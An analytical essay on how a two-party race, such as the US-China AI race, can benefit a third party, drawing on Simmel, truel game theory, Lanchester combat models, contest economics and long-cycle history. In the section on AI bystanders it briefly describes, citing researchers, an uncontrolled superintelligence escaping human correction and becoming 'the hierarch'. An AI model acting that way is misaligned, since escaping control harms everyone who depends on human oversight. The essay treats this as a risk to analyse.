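# When two-party technology races hand victory to a bystander

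## What it means for a bystander to win a race

When two rivals compete hard, a third party sometimes ends up better placed than either. In the 1980s Japan and Western Europe each developed a largely analogue system for high-definition television and tried to make it the world standard. American firms came in late with an all-digital design, and digital broadcasting later replaced both systems.

In a two-party race, two leading actors each try to reach a technology, or a level of military strength, before the other does. A bystander is any other actor, usually a state or a firm, though the term also includes an AI system that nobody controls. A bystander may be working on the same technology, as the American television firms were, while the two racers watch each other.

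### The third who rejoices

The German sociologist Georg Simmel called this pattern *tertius gaudens*, "the third who rejoices", a name scholars still use. He took it from a Latin proverb about what happens when two people quarrel, and discussed it at length in his *Soziologie* of 1908. *The Number of Members as Determining the Sociological Form of the Group*, an earlier version of the argument published in English in 1902, describes several ways for the third to profit. Sometimes the two rivals hold each other in check, and the third takes something that one of them would otherwise have contested. Sometimes one rival does the third a favour to hurt the other. Simmel traced the English laws protecting factory workers partly to the Tories' spite against Liberal manufacturers. Often both rivals bid for the third's support.

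A third party needs little strength to profit from such bidding. When two sides are nearly equal, a small addition to either one decides the outcome, so a minor party in a parliament can set hard terms for two large ones. Simmel thought that tension alone could have the same effect as open conflict, and cited a sixteenth-century saying that France and Spain were the scales of the European balance and England was its tongue. But he added that power held in reserve loses much of its force, so only a fairly strong third party can profit from the mere possibility of taking sides.

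The bystander's position is also fragile. It disappears once the two rivals unite, and Simmel observed that it can largely disappear even if they don't. In English heavy industry, trades such as the shipbuilders and the carpenters stopped work over who had the right to do a given job, and employers could threaten one trade with the other. A fixed wage for each kind of work would take away most of the employers' advantage, even if the trades stayed on bad terms.

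Some third parties have no chance to benefit from a quarrel between two others. Simmel's 1896 essay *Superiority and Subordination as Subject-matter of Sociology II* describes a small state that depends equally on two powerful neighbours. Each neighbour holds it responsible for what the other forced it to do, and the quarrel may crush it. To benefit, a third party needs some freedom of action before the quarrel begins.

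Simmel distinguished all this from *divide et impera*, "divide and rule", where the third party starts the quarrel. Nicholas Spykman's *The social Theory of Georg Simmel* (1925) explains that the *tertius gaudens* uses an existing opposition between the other two parties, while the divider creates one. Simmel's example is the Incas, who split a newly conquered people into two nearly equal halves and set magistrates of slightly different rank over them. This small difference bred more rivalry than equal ranks or a wide gap would have. Simmel conceded that the two patterns are hard to separate in practice. They still need different explanations, because a third party that provokes a quarrel owes much of its success to its own power and cunning. Such cases are therefore weak evidence about races that no outsider provoked.

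### Gaining, overtaking, becoming decisive

People use "won" to describe quite different results for a third party. It may have gained something, such as money, security or influence. It may have overtaken both racers in the thing they were racing for. Or it may have become decisive, able to settle the outcome for everyone else.

Simmel's factory workers gained from the feud between Tories and manufacturers but overtook neither. The American television firms overtook their rivals in one technology, but this gave the United States no power over Japan or Europe. In Simmel's account, Rome held back while envy and overconfidence divided Athens and Sparta, and then subdued Greece.

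The small party that holds the balance in a parliament is a harder case, because it does settle votes. But an actor is decisive only if it could keep its position even when the two rivals joined forces against it. The small party fails this test, because the two large parties can form a coalition whenever they like and leave it with no leverage. It has gained a great deal, but only for as long as the large parties stay apart and roughly equal.

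### The counterfactual test

A third party that prospers during a race may have prospered anyway. Simmel saw this in 1896, when he wrote that the weak third acquires an importance "which it would never have gained" had the two greater powers been at peace. Put as a comparison of probabilities, the claim is

P(bystander succeeds | race) > P(bystander succeeds | no race)

where "succeeds" has to mean the same grade of outcome on both sides. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a state has a 2 per cent chance of overtaking the leaders without a race and a 4 per cent chance with one. The race has doubled its chances, so the case passes the test. The state will still fail 24 times out of 25.

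The comparison also depends on what "no race" would look like. The two leaders might share what they know, one might dominate unchallenged, or both might compete at a gentler pace, and a bystander's prospects differ in each case. The answer can also differ by grade. A race may bring a small state generous offers from both sides but also push the leaders so far ahead that the small state can never catch them. Famous examples are a biased sample, since few people write about races in which the bystander got nothing.

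A company can overtake a leader without being a bystander to a race. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) recounts how Google developed the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, and published it in 2017. OpenAI, then a small lab, used it to overtake Google. But OpenAI got the architecture through open publication, and the account describes no race between Google and a second giant. The episode is therefore evidence that knowledge spreads to competitors, but it offers little evidence about races.

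### The racers and the bystanders in AI

The two states in the race are the United States and China. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, calls the AI world "currently bipolar". By his figures, the United States had forty notable models in 2024, China had fifteen and Europe had three. In May 2025, the United States held about 75 per cent of the world's GPU cluster performance (a measure of how well groups of AI chips work together) and China held 15 per cent.

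Private firms do most AI development in the United States. Segal puts American private investment in AI at more than $109 billion in 2024, compared with roughly $3.3 billion of federal money for non-defence AI research in fiscal 2025, and names Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as the largest sources of innovation. Well-known Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. The labs also compete with one another, so the race between the two states includes a race among many firms.

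A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Compute means the chips and processing time that developers use to train and run models. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run because its developer has released its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. On Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI 'race'?* (2026), R. David Edelman of MIT compared using a closed model to eating at a restaurant and using an open one to getting the recipe. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, would match people at nearly all cognitive tasks, and superintelligence would far exceed them. A lead is the distance between the first actor and the next, measured in months or units of capability. Edelman said the size of the American lead depends on whom you ask, "three months, six months, 18 months".

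The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term *decisive strategic advantage* for a lead so large that its holder could dominate the world. It is the extreme form of becoming decisive, and much of the argument about AI depends on whether anyone could gain such a lead.

Several kinds of bystander might profit from this contest. One is a state outside it, particularly a middle power, which has real economic or diplomatic weight but does not build leading frontier models. Segal says the European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea hope for an advantage in some part of the supply chain, such as energy, chips or talent. He doubts they can get far, because they may never catch up if frontier development keeps demanding colossal resources and AI begins to speed up its own improvement. A smaller lab, in either country or elsewhere, might also profit.

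The last is an uncontrolled system, an AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend and that people can no longer correct or stop. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that a state with a decisive advantage could turn international anarchy into a hierarchy, and that a superintelligence outside human control "might itself become the hierarch". Such a system fits Simmel's scheme badly because his third party exists before the quarrel or forms beside it, whereas the racers would have built this one themselves.

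### Whether there is a race at all

American officials have talked as though the matter were settled. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 says that the country "is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. In a November 2024 report, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission advised Congress to set up a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, cites Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic as arguing that a more democratic world depends on democracies reaching AGI before authoritarian states do.

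The serious argument for the word "race" is that the first state to build superintelligence could dominate all the others. If so, a lead of a few months might matter more than everything else the two countries compete over. Each would then have reason to hurry even if it would rather not, because it could not be sure that the other was holding back. The argument would be stronger if AI systems improved their own successors, since a small lead could compound into a large one.

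Arbel and Tokson give the best reply, which is that a race has a finish line and AI has none short of one country conquering or permanently disabling the other. They also argue that a leader's advances tend to spread to its competitors. OpenAI released o1, its first model built to reason at length before answering, in September 2024 and kept quiet about its methods. The release alone showed competitors that the approach worked, and the Chinese firm DeepSeek released its own version, R1, four months later. A leader that speeds up may therefore speed up its follower too. Arbel and Tokson expect AI self-improvement to bring diminishing returns, with hardware and electricity as the bottlenecks, so a rival could catch up once its own systems began improving themselves. They acknowledge exceptions, since makers of stealth aircraft and of the most advanced chip-printing machines have kept their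 leads for decades. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* similarly criticizes treating AI as a contest with a single finish line and a single victor.

There is also doubt about whether China is trying to win. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage saying that "a race needs at least two competitors trying to win", and places the real race to AGI among mostly American companies. Rendall and colleagues also find that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, described the Chinese in June 2026 as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled": they want AI in factories, hospitals and government offices, and few of their developers make AGI the overriding goal. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as racing for other kinds of progress.

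The experts' views do not divide neatly, though. Edelman, in the same conversation as Chan, thought the idea of a race was "more baked into the dynamic in China" and served in Washington mostly to justify policy after the fact. Chan had said that the word "flattens everything", but he adopted it after Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model in July. In *Why Washington fears China's open source AI*, he calls the rivalry "a contest between nations over global power and influence".

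Liu and Widder's *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (2026) compares how the US government, Chinese state media and online publics in both countries discussed DeepSeek. American officials took the Nvidia chips behind R1 as proof that export controls leaked and needed tightening, while the Chinese state news agency Xinhua took R1 as proof that the blockade had failed and that China should rely on itself. Talk of a race justifies spending and controls, which people then cite as proof of the race. Liu and Widder conclude that the commentary does more than describe an existing race. They seem right about how the race began, but a belief that changes budgets and chip shipments affects third parties, whatever its origin. Arbel and Tokson also warn that the metaphor may create the dynamic it is meant to describe.

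On this evidence, it looks doubtful that both governments are sprinting for superintelligence. There is good evidence for a looser version of the race, in which each country tracks the other's progress and sets at least some of its policy in response. Diplomacy has not ended this, although Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to open a channel on AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*) and in November that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the same week as the November agreement, CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed new American curbs on AI chips among the threats to the détente.

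If knowledge leaks as fast as Arbel and Tokson believe, bystanders are more likely to catch up with the leaders, but for the same reason neither group is likely to gain a decisive lead. If leads compound instead, a bystander is unlikely to overtake anyone, unless the bystander is the AI system itself.

### How rivalry could help an outsider

Several mechanisms could produce the pattern, and some need much less than a full sprint:

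- In a three-way fight the two strongest have reason to aim at each other first, which can leave the weakest with the best odds.
- Rivals can spend so much of their strength on each other that a third power outlasts or outgrows both.
- Restrictions that two countries place on each other's trade can open markets to suppliers in a third.
- Two leaders can commit themselves to one technical path while an outsider, with nothing sunk in it, takes a better one.
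- States that belong to neither camp can collect offers from both.
- A smaller lab can pick up what the leaders have discovered, at a fraction of the cost, and perhaps pass them.
- Racers in a hurry may cut back on testing and safeguards, which makes it more likely that someone builds a system nobody can control.
- Once such a system exists, mutual distrust may keep the rivals from acting together to stop it.

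## Why the weakest of three can have the best odds

A truel is a duel with three participants, each free to choose whom to aim at. The economist Martin Shubik coined the name in the 1960s for a game that had already appeared in puzzle books. Its best-known result is that the worst shot can be the most likely to survive. The truel is a simple, exact model of a bystander who profits from a fight between two stronger parties, and it shows how strong the bystander has to be.

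### A three-way fight, step by step

In *Truels, or the survival of the weakest*, Amengual and Toral analyse the random truel. The best player always hits, the middle player hits 80 per cent of the time and the weakest 50 per cent. Each turn, a draw with equal odds picks one surviving player to shoot. The shooter chooses a target, and a hit eliminates that target. Players cannot form alliances, and play continues until only one is left.

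Suppose everyone aims at the stronger of their two opponents. The best player then aims at the middle player, and both of the others aim at the best. Nobody aims at the weakest. On any turn with all three alive, the middle player dies with probability 1/3, because the best player gets the turn a third of the time and never misses. The best player dies with probability (0.8 + 0.5)/3. Turns on which everyone survives change nothing, so the chances of dying first are

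P(middle player dies first) = 1/2.3 = 0.435

P(best player dies first) = 1.3/2.3 = 0.565

The two survivors then fight a duel, in which each player's chance of winning is proportional to its accuracy. The best player beats the weakest with probability 1/1.5, or 0.667. The middle player beats the weakest with probability 0.8/1.3, or 0.615. Multiplying the two stages together gives each player's chance of winning the whole game:

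Best: 0.435 × 0.667 = 0.290

Middle: 0.565 × 0.615 = 0.348

Weakest: 0.435 × 0.333 + 0.565 × 0.385 = 0.362

The weakest player is less likely than either opponent to win a duel between them, but it has the best odds overall because it always reaches the final duel. The best player gets there only 43 per cent of the time and the middle player 57 per cent.

Each player does best to aim at its stronger opponent. A miss has the same effect whoever the target was, but a hit leaves the shooter in a duel with the other opponent, and every player would rather face the weaker one. Amengual and Toral calculated that if one player alone switches target, its odds of winning fall from 0.290 to 0.242 for the best player, from 0.348 to 0.288 for the middle player, and from 0.362 to 0.351 for the weakest. Game theorists call such a set of choices a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can do better by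 changing its own choice alone. Even if the best player sees that its feud with the middle player helps the weakest, it has no better move.

### How weak is too weak

A player who hits half the time isn't very weak, so suppose the third player hits only one time in ten and the other two are as before. The best player dies first with probability 0.9/1.9 and the middle player with probability 1/1.9. The weakest still reaches every final duel, but wins only 9 per cent of those against the best player and 11 per cent of those against the middle one.

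| Weakest player's accuracy | How players choose targets | Best player's odds | Middle player's odds | Weakest player's odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | At random | 0.435 | 0.348 | 0.217 |
| 0.5 | Stronger opponent | 0.290 | 0.348 | 0.362 |
| 0.1 | At random | 0.526 | 0.421 | 0.053 |
| 0.1 | Stronger opponent | 0.478 | 0.421 | 0.100 |

The feud between the two stronger players nearly doubles the weakest player's odds, from about 5 to 10 per cent, but the weakest is still far behind both of them. The middle player's odds are the same under either rule, so the weakest player's gain exactly equals the strongest player's loss.

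The general formula explains the pattern. For accuracies a > b > c, Toral and Amengual, in *Distribution of winners in truel games*, give the weakest player's odds as

c(c + 2a) / [(a + c)(a + b + c)]

If everyone fired at random, the weakest player's odds would be c/(a + b + c). Dividing the first expression by the second gives 1 + a/(a + c), which lies between 1.5 and 2, so the feud raises the weakest player's odds by at least half but never doubles them. The proportional gain is largest for very weak players, whose odds are close to zero to begin with.

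By the same formulas, the weakest player becomes the favourite only when it overtakes both rivals. Its chance of winning exceeds the best player's once its accuracy is more than about 41 per cent of the best player's, whatever the middle player's accuracy. To overtake the middle player as well, it needs an accuracy of about 0.48 if the middle player's is 0.8 and the best player never misses. Being ignored helps every weak player, but only a near-peer becomes the favourite. Both weak players in the table pass the counterfactual test, but the one with an accuracy of 0.1 still loses nine times in ten.

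Such near-peers are a minority. If the best player never misses and the other two players' accuracies are equally likely to be anything below 100 per cent, the best player is the favourite in about 52 per cent of cases, the weakest in 28 per cent and the middle player in 19 per cent.

### When holding fire pays

A fixed shooting order can help the weakest player even more. In the sequential truel, the weakest player shoots first, the middle player second and the best player third, and then the order repeats. With accuracies of 0.5, 0.8 and 1, the weakest player should miss on purpose. If it kills the best player, the middle player shoots at it next. If it misses, the middle player shoots at the best player, who shoots back if still alive, so one of them is dead before the weakest player's next turn. The weakest player then has the first shot in the final duel. Missing on purpose gives it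 a 54 per cent chance of winning, compared with 33 per cent if it shoots at the best player. The best player's chance is at most 10 per cent.

Marc Kilgour, who worked out the equilibria of many kinds of truel in the 1970s, found that either firing or holding fire can be right, depending on the three players' accuracies. Under his condition, which Toral and Amengual reproduce, the weakest player facing a perfect shot should hold fire whenever the middle player hits more than about 38 per cent of the time. But holding fire can't make up for a large gap in accuracy. A player with an accuracy of 0.1 who moves first and holds fire against the same two opponents wins only about 12 per cent of the time.

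The order of play can change who has the best odds. In a puzzle from *Truel in the Sun* (2020), Arnold shoots first and hits 30 per cent of the time, Bert shoots second and never misses, and Charlie shoots third and hits half the time. Arnold should again miss on purpose. Bert then kills Charlie, and Arnold gets one shot at Bert. If Arnold misses, Bert kills him, so the best shot wins 70 per cent of the time. If Charlie shot before Bert, Arnold would be the narrow favourite, with 38 per cent to Bert's 35. In a 1997 survey of truels that *Truel in the Sun* summarises, Kilgour and Steven Brams warned that "optimal play can be very sensitive to slight changes in the rules". But they still counted the weakness of the best marksman and the fragility of pacts among the robust findings.

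The two stronger players can also pass instead of shooting. Suppose the game ends without a winner once all three players pass in a row, and the weakest has the last turn. The stronger two can then pass and force the weakest to shoot at one of them. With accuracies of 1, 0.9 and 0.8, the best player wins about 75 per cent of the time in one such equilibrium, compared with 2 per cent if the stronger two shot at each other. The stronger two need no explicit agreement, only strategies that depend on earlier rounds.

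Rivals may also leave a player alone because each has a worse enemy, even if that player is no weaker than they are. In *Cooperative vs. Non-Cooperative Truels*, Bossert, Brams and Kilgour (2000) gave all three players perfect aim and assumed that each disliked one opponent more than the other. If the players shoot in turn for more than one round, a player who is neither opponent's main enemy ends up as the sole survivor. If they all shoot at once over several rounds, the equilibrium leaves nobody alive. Everyone holding fire is never a Nash equilibrium in any of these games, although it can be stable in the simultaneous version if the players can make binding agreements.

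### Where strength still wins

The best player recovers its advantage over many fights. Amengual and Toral imagined a league with players of every accuracy from 0 to 100 per cent, in which all possible trios play a random truel. Players with perfect accuracy win most often. A weak player may be the favourite against two opponents, but it isn't against many of the other pairs it meets in the league. But when the weakest player in each trio shoots first, the most successful players are those who hit about 55 per cent of the time.

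They also replaced killing with persuasion. A successful shot converts the target to the shooter's opinion, and the convert argues for that opinion from then on. With persuasive powers of 1, 0.8 and 0.5, the best player's opinion prevails 38.6 per cent of the time, the middle player's 37.8 per cent and the weakest player's 23.4 per cent. The weakest player loses its advantage because each successful shot strengthens the shooter's side.

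Adding players makes things worse for the best shooter, who is everyone else's target. In simulations with four players, the best shooters tended to die first. But the weakest player also has more rivals to outlast, so a result about three contestants doesn't carry over directly to a field of many firms or states.

### What people did in the laboratory

Equilibrium calculations assume that everyone reasons correctly. Cole (1970), in *Uelative Conflict*, had people play truels in a psychology laboratory, with 624 games for each of six distributions of strength. The players started with equal points and attacked simultaneously in each round. A player's strength was the number of points each of their attacks destroyed.

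Shubik predicted that when strengths were close, the strongest player would survive least often and the weakest most often. In his example, each player had one attack, with hit chances of 80, 70 and 60 per cent, and their survival chances were 26, 49 and 82 per cent. (These add up to more than 100 because more than one player could survive.) Cole's results followed this order when strengths were 8, 6 and 4: the weakest player survived in about 164 games, the middle player in 121 and the strongest in 108. With strengths of 9, 6 and 3, the strongest survived in 80 games, the weakest in 70 and the middle player in 45. The only statistically significant advantage belonged to a player so strong that it could not lose, and Cole concluded that the data did not support Shubik's prediction.

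The most common outcome in both sets of games was that nobody survived, which happened in 231 games in the first set and 429 in the second. A random truel can't end like this, because only one player shoots at a time. In a version that let players pass, they still attacked on average in at least 83 per cent of their opportunities.

Most other experiments on groups of three allowed alliances and tested a theory by the sociologist Theodore Caplow, who developed Simmel's idea that the weak can gain an advantage over the strong. Preston (1964) explains in *Temporary Coalitions in the Process of Coalition Formation* that Caplow classified trios by their members' relative strength. If one member outweighs the other two combined, he expected few alliances because they would serve little purpose. If any two members can beat the third, he expected the two strongest to be the least likely pair, which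 puts the weakest in demand.

Vinacke and Arkoff tested the theory in 1957 with thirty groups of three men and a board game. Each player had a weight, and after each throw of a die, every player moved forward by the number on the die times his weight. The first to cover the 67 spaces won 100 points, so a player with a weight of 4 was bound to beat players with 3 and 2 if everyone played alone. But any two players could form an alliance, add their weights and move as one. They had to agree how to divide the points, and they could not break the alliance during that game. Each group played three games with each of six sets of weights. The points had no cash value (Vinacke and Gullickson, 1963, *Age- and Sex-Differences in the Formation of Coalitions*).

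The 90 games with weights of 4, 3 and 2 produced 88 alliances. By Cole's tabulation, 59 joined the two weaker players, 20 joined the strongest and the weakest, and only 9 joined the two strongest. The weakest player was in 79 of the 88 alliances and the strongest in 29. This is good evidence that a weak third party can be a popular partner, but less good evidence that it wins, because the stronger member of an alliance tended to get the larger share of the points.

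Later experiments found several limits to the effect:

- **Experience.** Any two players could beat the third, so the weights made no difference to who needed whom. Kelley and Arrowood had groups play twenty games with the same 4-3-2 weights. In the later games, Preston reports, the players' choices came closer to treating all three as equals.
- **Price.** When Cole made partners divide the prize in proportion to their strength, 107 of 113 alliances joined the two weaker players. When partners had to divide it equally, only 75 of 145 did. A good part of a weak partner's appeal is that it costs less.
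- **Who is playing.** Vinacke and Gullickson found that 93 per cent of groups of male students formed a two-person alliance in every 4-3-2 game, compared with 63 per cent of groups of female students and 10 to 20 per cent of groups of seven- and eight-year-olds. The children were much likelier to form no alliance or to share the win among all three.
- **Uncertain victory.** In the board game an alliance of any two was certain to win. *The use of achieved power in a probabilistic mixed-motive coalition situation* (1972) describes an experiment with 135 men in which it only improved the odds. The men preferred the stronger partner, the opposite of what Caplow's theory would suggest.

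Binding alliances are also a generous assumption. Preston had forty groups play thirty games each under rules that let partners split up at any point. At first, players mostly joined the stronger opponent, even though those who joined the weaker one scored higher. Competitive players kept making this mistake, while cooperative ones gradually moved towards the weaker partner. In Cole's truels, at strengths of 8, 6 and 4, people formed 58 alliances when partners could not attack each other, and 17 when partners could attack each other once the third player was out.

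A common opponent can remove the weak player's special position. Vinacke (1963), in *Intra-Group Power Relations, Strategy, and Decisions in Inter-Triad Competition*, set groups of three against other groups of three for small cash prizes. In most groups, all three members agreed on their decisions in more than half of the games, regardless of who had the most votes. In the original board game, only two of the thirty male groups ever formed an alliance of all three.

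### What carries over to a technology race

A technology race meets one important condition of the truel. The leaders can choose whom to hinder, and each has most reason to hinder the other, because hindering a distant third party would leave the main rival in place. The United States directs its strictest chip controls at rivals such as China, and a friendly middle power with a modest AI industry has less to fear from either side. The experiments suggest that people tend to think this way, though less reliably than the theory assumes.

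It is much less clear that any third party is close enough to benefit. Europe is far behind both leaders in Segal's counts of notable AI models. It looks more like the player with an accuracy of 0.1 than the one with 0.5, though a count of models isn't a hit probability. The gaps between AI firms may be much narrower, so a smaller lab may not be as far behind.

The most serious difference is how the rivals use their effort. Truel players spend every turn shooting at somebody and their accuracy never changes, whereas companies and states in a technology race put most of their effort into improving themselves. The two strong players in the random truel might respond to their feud by practising until the third player, once half as accurate as the best, is only a tenth as accurate. If the ratio between the two strong players' accuracies stays the same, the third player's chance of winning falls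 from 36 per cent to 10, even though nobody has shot at it. A race can therefore harm a bystander even when both leaders ignore it.

Hits also do less damage in a technology race. A hit eliminates a truel player, but a country that loses access to some chips stays in the race and works on substitutes. Damage that builds up slowly is better described by models of attrition, where the outcome depends on how fast each side can replace its losses. The winner of an encounter may also absorb the loser's strength instead of destroying it, for example by buying a rival firm or hiring its engineers. That is closer to Amengual and Toral's persuasion game, in which the weakest player is no longer the favourite.

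The prize is different too. A truel has a single winner, whose victory is final because both opponents are dead. Several countries can prosper from the same technology, which gives the leaders some reason not to fight to the finish. A third party that overtook two damaged rivals would still have to deal with both, and they could join forces against it.

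## How rivals wear each other down, and who led afterwards

In a truel, a single hit removes a player, but most rivals wear each other down over months or years. A third party can then benefit just by being fresh when they finish. How much it benefits depends on what the rivals lose and what the winner gains. The bystander's prospects look good in a model of battle but poor in a model of competitive spending.

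### A fresh force against a tired winner

In 1916 the engineer Frederick Lanchester published equations for a battle between two armies. R and G are the numbers of red and green units still fighting. Each red unit destroys r green units per unit of time, and each green unit destroys g red ones, so

dR/dt = −gG

dG/dt = −rR

In *Lanchester combat models*, MacKay (2005) divides one equation by the other and integrates to show that rR² − gG² stays constant throughout the battle. If it starts positive, only green can reach zero, so red wins. An army's strength is therefore the effectiveness of its units multiplied by the square of their number, a result known as Lanchester's square law.

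Suppose two armies of equal quality fight to the end, one with 100 units and the other with 90. The larger army wins and keeps

√(100² − 90²) = √1,900 ≈ 44 units

A fresh army of 50 then attacks the survivors and wins with √(50² − 1,900), or about 24, units left. If it had attacked the army of 100 at the start, it would have lost all 50 units and left its enemy with about 87.

The third army only has to outnumber the survivors, and how many survive depends on how evenly matched the first two armies were. The table below gives the number of survivors when the strongest army starts with 100 units. The last column uses Lanchester's linear law, under which strength is proportional to numbers and the number of survivors is the difference in size between the two armies. Lanchester applied this law to hand-to-hand fighting, and it also describes artillery firing blindly into an area.

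| Second army's size | Survivors under the square law | Survivors under the linear law |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 14 | 1 |
| 90 | 44 | 10 |
| 75 | 66 | 25 |
| 50 | 87 | 50 |

A bystander with quite a small army can beat the winner of a close fight, but after a lopsided fight under the square law, the bystander has to be nearly as strong as the winner was at the start.

Meeting enemies one at a time is a big advantage in itself. In MacKay's example, an army faces twice its own number, but each of its units is three times as effective. It loses if the whole enemy force fights together, but if it can fight the two halves in turn, it wins with nearly 60 per cent of its units left. A bystander that waits while two rivals fight gets the same advantage, and it only has to fight the winner because the other rival has already been defeated.

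The third army does have to wait, though. *A Generalization of Lanchester's Model of Warfare* (Cangiotti, Capolli and Sensi, 2021) extends the linear law to three armies. If all three fight one another at once and divide their fire equally, the strongest always wins and the other two dwindle to nothing. In such a battle, an army of 50 that joined the fight between the armies of 100 and 90 would be destroyed.

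If the 50 and the 90 instead ally against the 100, they end up with about 32 and 58 units in the model. Both allies lose the same share of their strength, so the smaller one is on the winning side but no closer to overtaking its partner. It could overtake only by leaving most of the fighting to the larger ally.

These equations are more useful for reasoning than for forecasting. MacKay reports that they fit records of real battles such as Kursk rather badly. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) objects that they are deterministic, so the stronger side always wins. They also leave out reinforcements. If the tired winner can add seven units to its 44 before the bystander's army of 50 arrives, the bystander loses.

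### What the winner gets for its trouble

Lanchester's armies win nothing except survival. Racers want something, and economists often describe their position with a contest that bears the name of Gordon Tullock. Two equal rivals compete for a prize worth V. One spends x and the other spends y, neither gets its money back, and the first wins with probability x/(x + y). Its expected gain is

V · x/(x + y) − x

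The first rival should keep spending until one more unit of money adds one unit to its expected winnings, which happens when V · y/(x + y)² = 1. Since the rivals are equal, x = y, and each spends V/4, so together they spend half the value of the prize. After subtracting its own spending, the winner gains 3V/4 and the loser loses V/4.

Three states each start with a wealth of 100, and two of them compete for a prize worth 40 while the third, the bystander, stays out. Each racer spends 10, so the winner finishes with 130, the loser with 90 and the bystander with 100. The bystander is now ahead of the loser but well behind the winner. A larger prize doesn't help the bystander catch the winner because, as *Success functions in large contests* (2024) points out, rivals in this kind of contest spend the same share of the prize whatever it is worth.

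Rivals spend more when slightly outspending the other side greatly improves the odds of winning. *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) covers contests in which each side's odds depend on the square, or a higher power, of its spending. In these contests, the rivals' combined spending equals the value of the prize on average. With squares, each racer in the example would spend 20, and the winner would still finish with 120.

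The bystander can overtake both racers only if they overestimate the prize or damage each other beyond what they spend, as in a war. If they spend as though the prize were worth 40 and it turns out to be worth 5, the winner finishes with 95 and the loser with 90, both behind the bystander. In general, without such damage, the winner falls behind the bystander only if the prize is worth less than a quarter of what the rivals believed.

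Deng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests*, show that a long race is often no more ruinous than a short one. They analyse contests made up of many battles, such as a best-of-nine series or a tug-of-war in which one side must get a certain number of wins ahead. However long such a contest runs, total spending stays below the value of the prize by a fixed margin. The side that falls behind gets discouraged and spends less, so the leader can win without spending much.

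They also find an exception in which rivals together spend almost as much as the prize is worth. This happens when the leader still has reason to push for the finish but can always lose its lead, for instance if victory requires a long run of consecutive wins. Deng and colleagues suggest that competition over emerging technologies can work like this. Racers should therefore spend more when the lead keeps changing hands than when one of them pulls away early.

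In these contests the bystander may also do better by joining in. If a third state as capable as the other two enters, each of the three spends two ninths of V and can expect to gain one ninth. With only two in the race, those two would each have expected to gain a quarter of V, and the third state would have gained nothing.

### Five centuries of leaders and challengers

The theory of long cycles offers a historical test. In *The Evolution of Global Politics*, Modelski (1995) argues that single states have led world politics in succession since about 1500, mainly through sea power and trade. Each cycle lasts about a century, and a generation of "global war" decides who leads next. Goldstein, in *The War/Hegemony Debate 2*, lists Modelski's leaders alongside their challengers and adds the Soviet Union as the latest. The last column below follows from the sequence.

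| Global war | Leader that emerged | Its main challenger | Who led after that challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1494–1517 | Portugal | Spain | Dutch Republic |
| 1579–1609 | Dutch Republic | France | Britain |
| 1688–1713 | Britain | France | Britain |
| 1792–1815 | Britain | Germany | United States |
| 1914–1945 | United States | Soviet Union | United States |

A third state took the lead in three of the five contests, and the existing leader kept it in the other two, so no challenger won. At first sight, this strongly supports the idea that rivals hand victory to somebody else.

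Five cases are weak evidence, however. Modelski counts about four states with a serious naval stake in world affairs at any one time. If the leader, the challenger and two others had equal chances of winning each contest, third parties would win at least three of the five half the time by luck alone.

The challengers' perfect record of failure is also partly a matter of definition. Modelski defines the challenger as the state that leads the losing coalition in the next global war, and the leader as the state that leads the winning one. If Germany had won, the table would list it as a leader. Goldstein notes that Jack Levy uses "leading power" for states that threatened to dominate Europe, such as France and Germany, which Modelski calls challengers.

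Historians also disagree about who was racing whom. Immanuel Wallerstein recognises only three periods of dominance: the Dutch from 1625 to 1672, the British from 1815 to 1873 and the American from 1945 to 1967. In his account, two powers compete to succeed a declining leader. England and France competed to succeed the Dutch, and the United States and Germany to succeed Britain. Each time, one of the two won and made the old leader its junior partner. Wallerstein therefore sees a racer winning in the same events that look like third-party victories in Modelski's scheme.

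The successors were seldom bystanders. The Dutch were rebels against Spain, which had seized Portugal in 1580. When the Spanish king banned trade with the rebels, they sailed to Asia and took over the spice trade that had come through Lisbon. England fought France alongside the Dutch. According to Modelski, the English navy took on most of the war at sea while the Dutch concentrated on the land campaigns and let their fleet decline. England did gain at Dutch expense, but the division of labour mattered as much as exhaustion.

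The timing raises a further doubt. Goldstein cites naval data from William Thompson in which England passed the Dutch in 1676, twelve years before the war that is supposed to have put England ahead. The United States passed Britain in 1941. It is the closest to a bystander in the table because it stayed out of the first years of both world wars. But it was already the world's largest industrial power in 1914, before the two rivals began to fight. The wars probably turned that economic lead into political leadership much faster than peace would have.

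The better evidence that rivals exhaust each other is financial. Karen Rasler and Thompson, whose work Goldstein summarises, found that the winners of these wars owed much of their success to cheap credit. Spain, a loser, declared bankruptcy six times between 1557 and 1647. But each victory left the winner with a higher permanent debt, which later helped undermine its position. Fighting off one challenger can therefore weaken a leader long before the next contest, though rising debt doesn't determine which state benefits.

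Forecasts are a fairer test than explanations after the fact. In the 1980s Wallerstein named Japan and Western Europe as the contenders to succeed the United States, and Modelski was among those who expected the Soviet Union to be the next challenger. None of the three now looks like the main rival. Modelski's timetable has the next decisive phase starting in 2026, and he hoped that democracies could get through it without a global war.

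### Wars in which a third force took over

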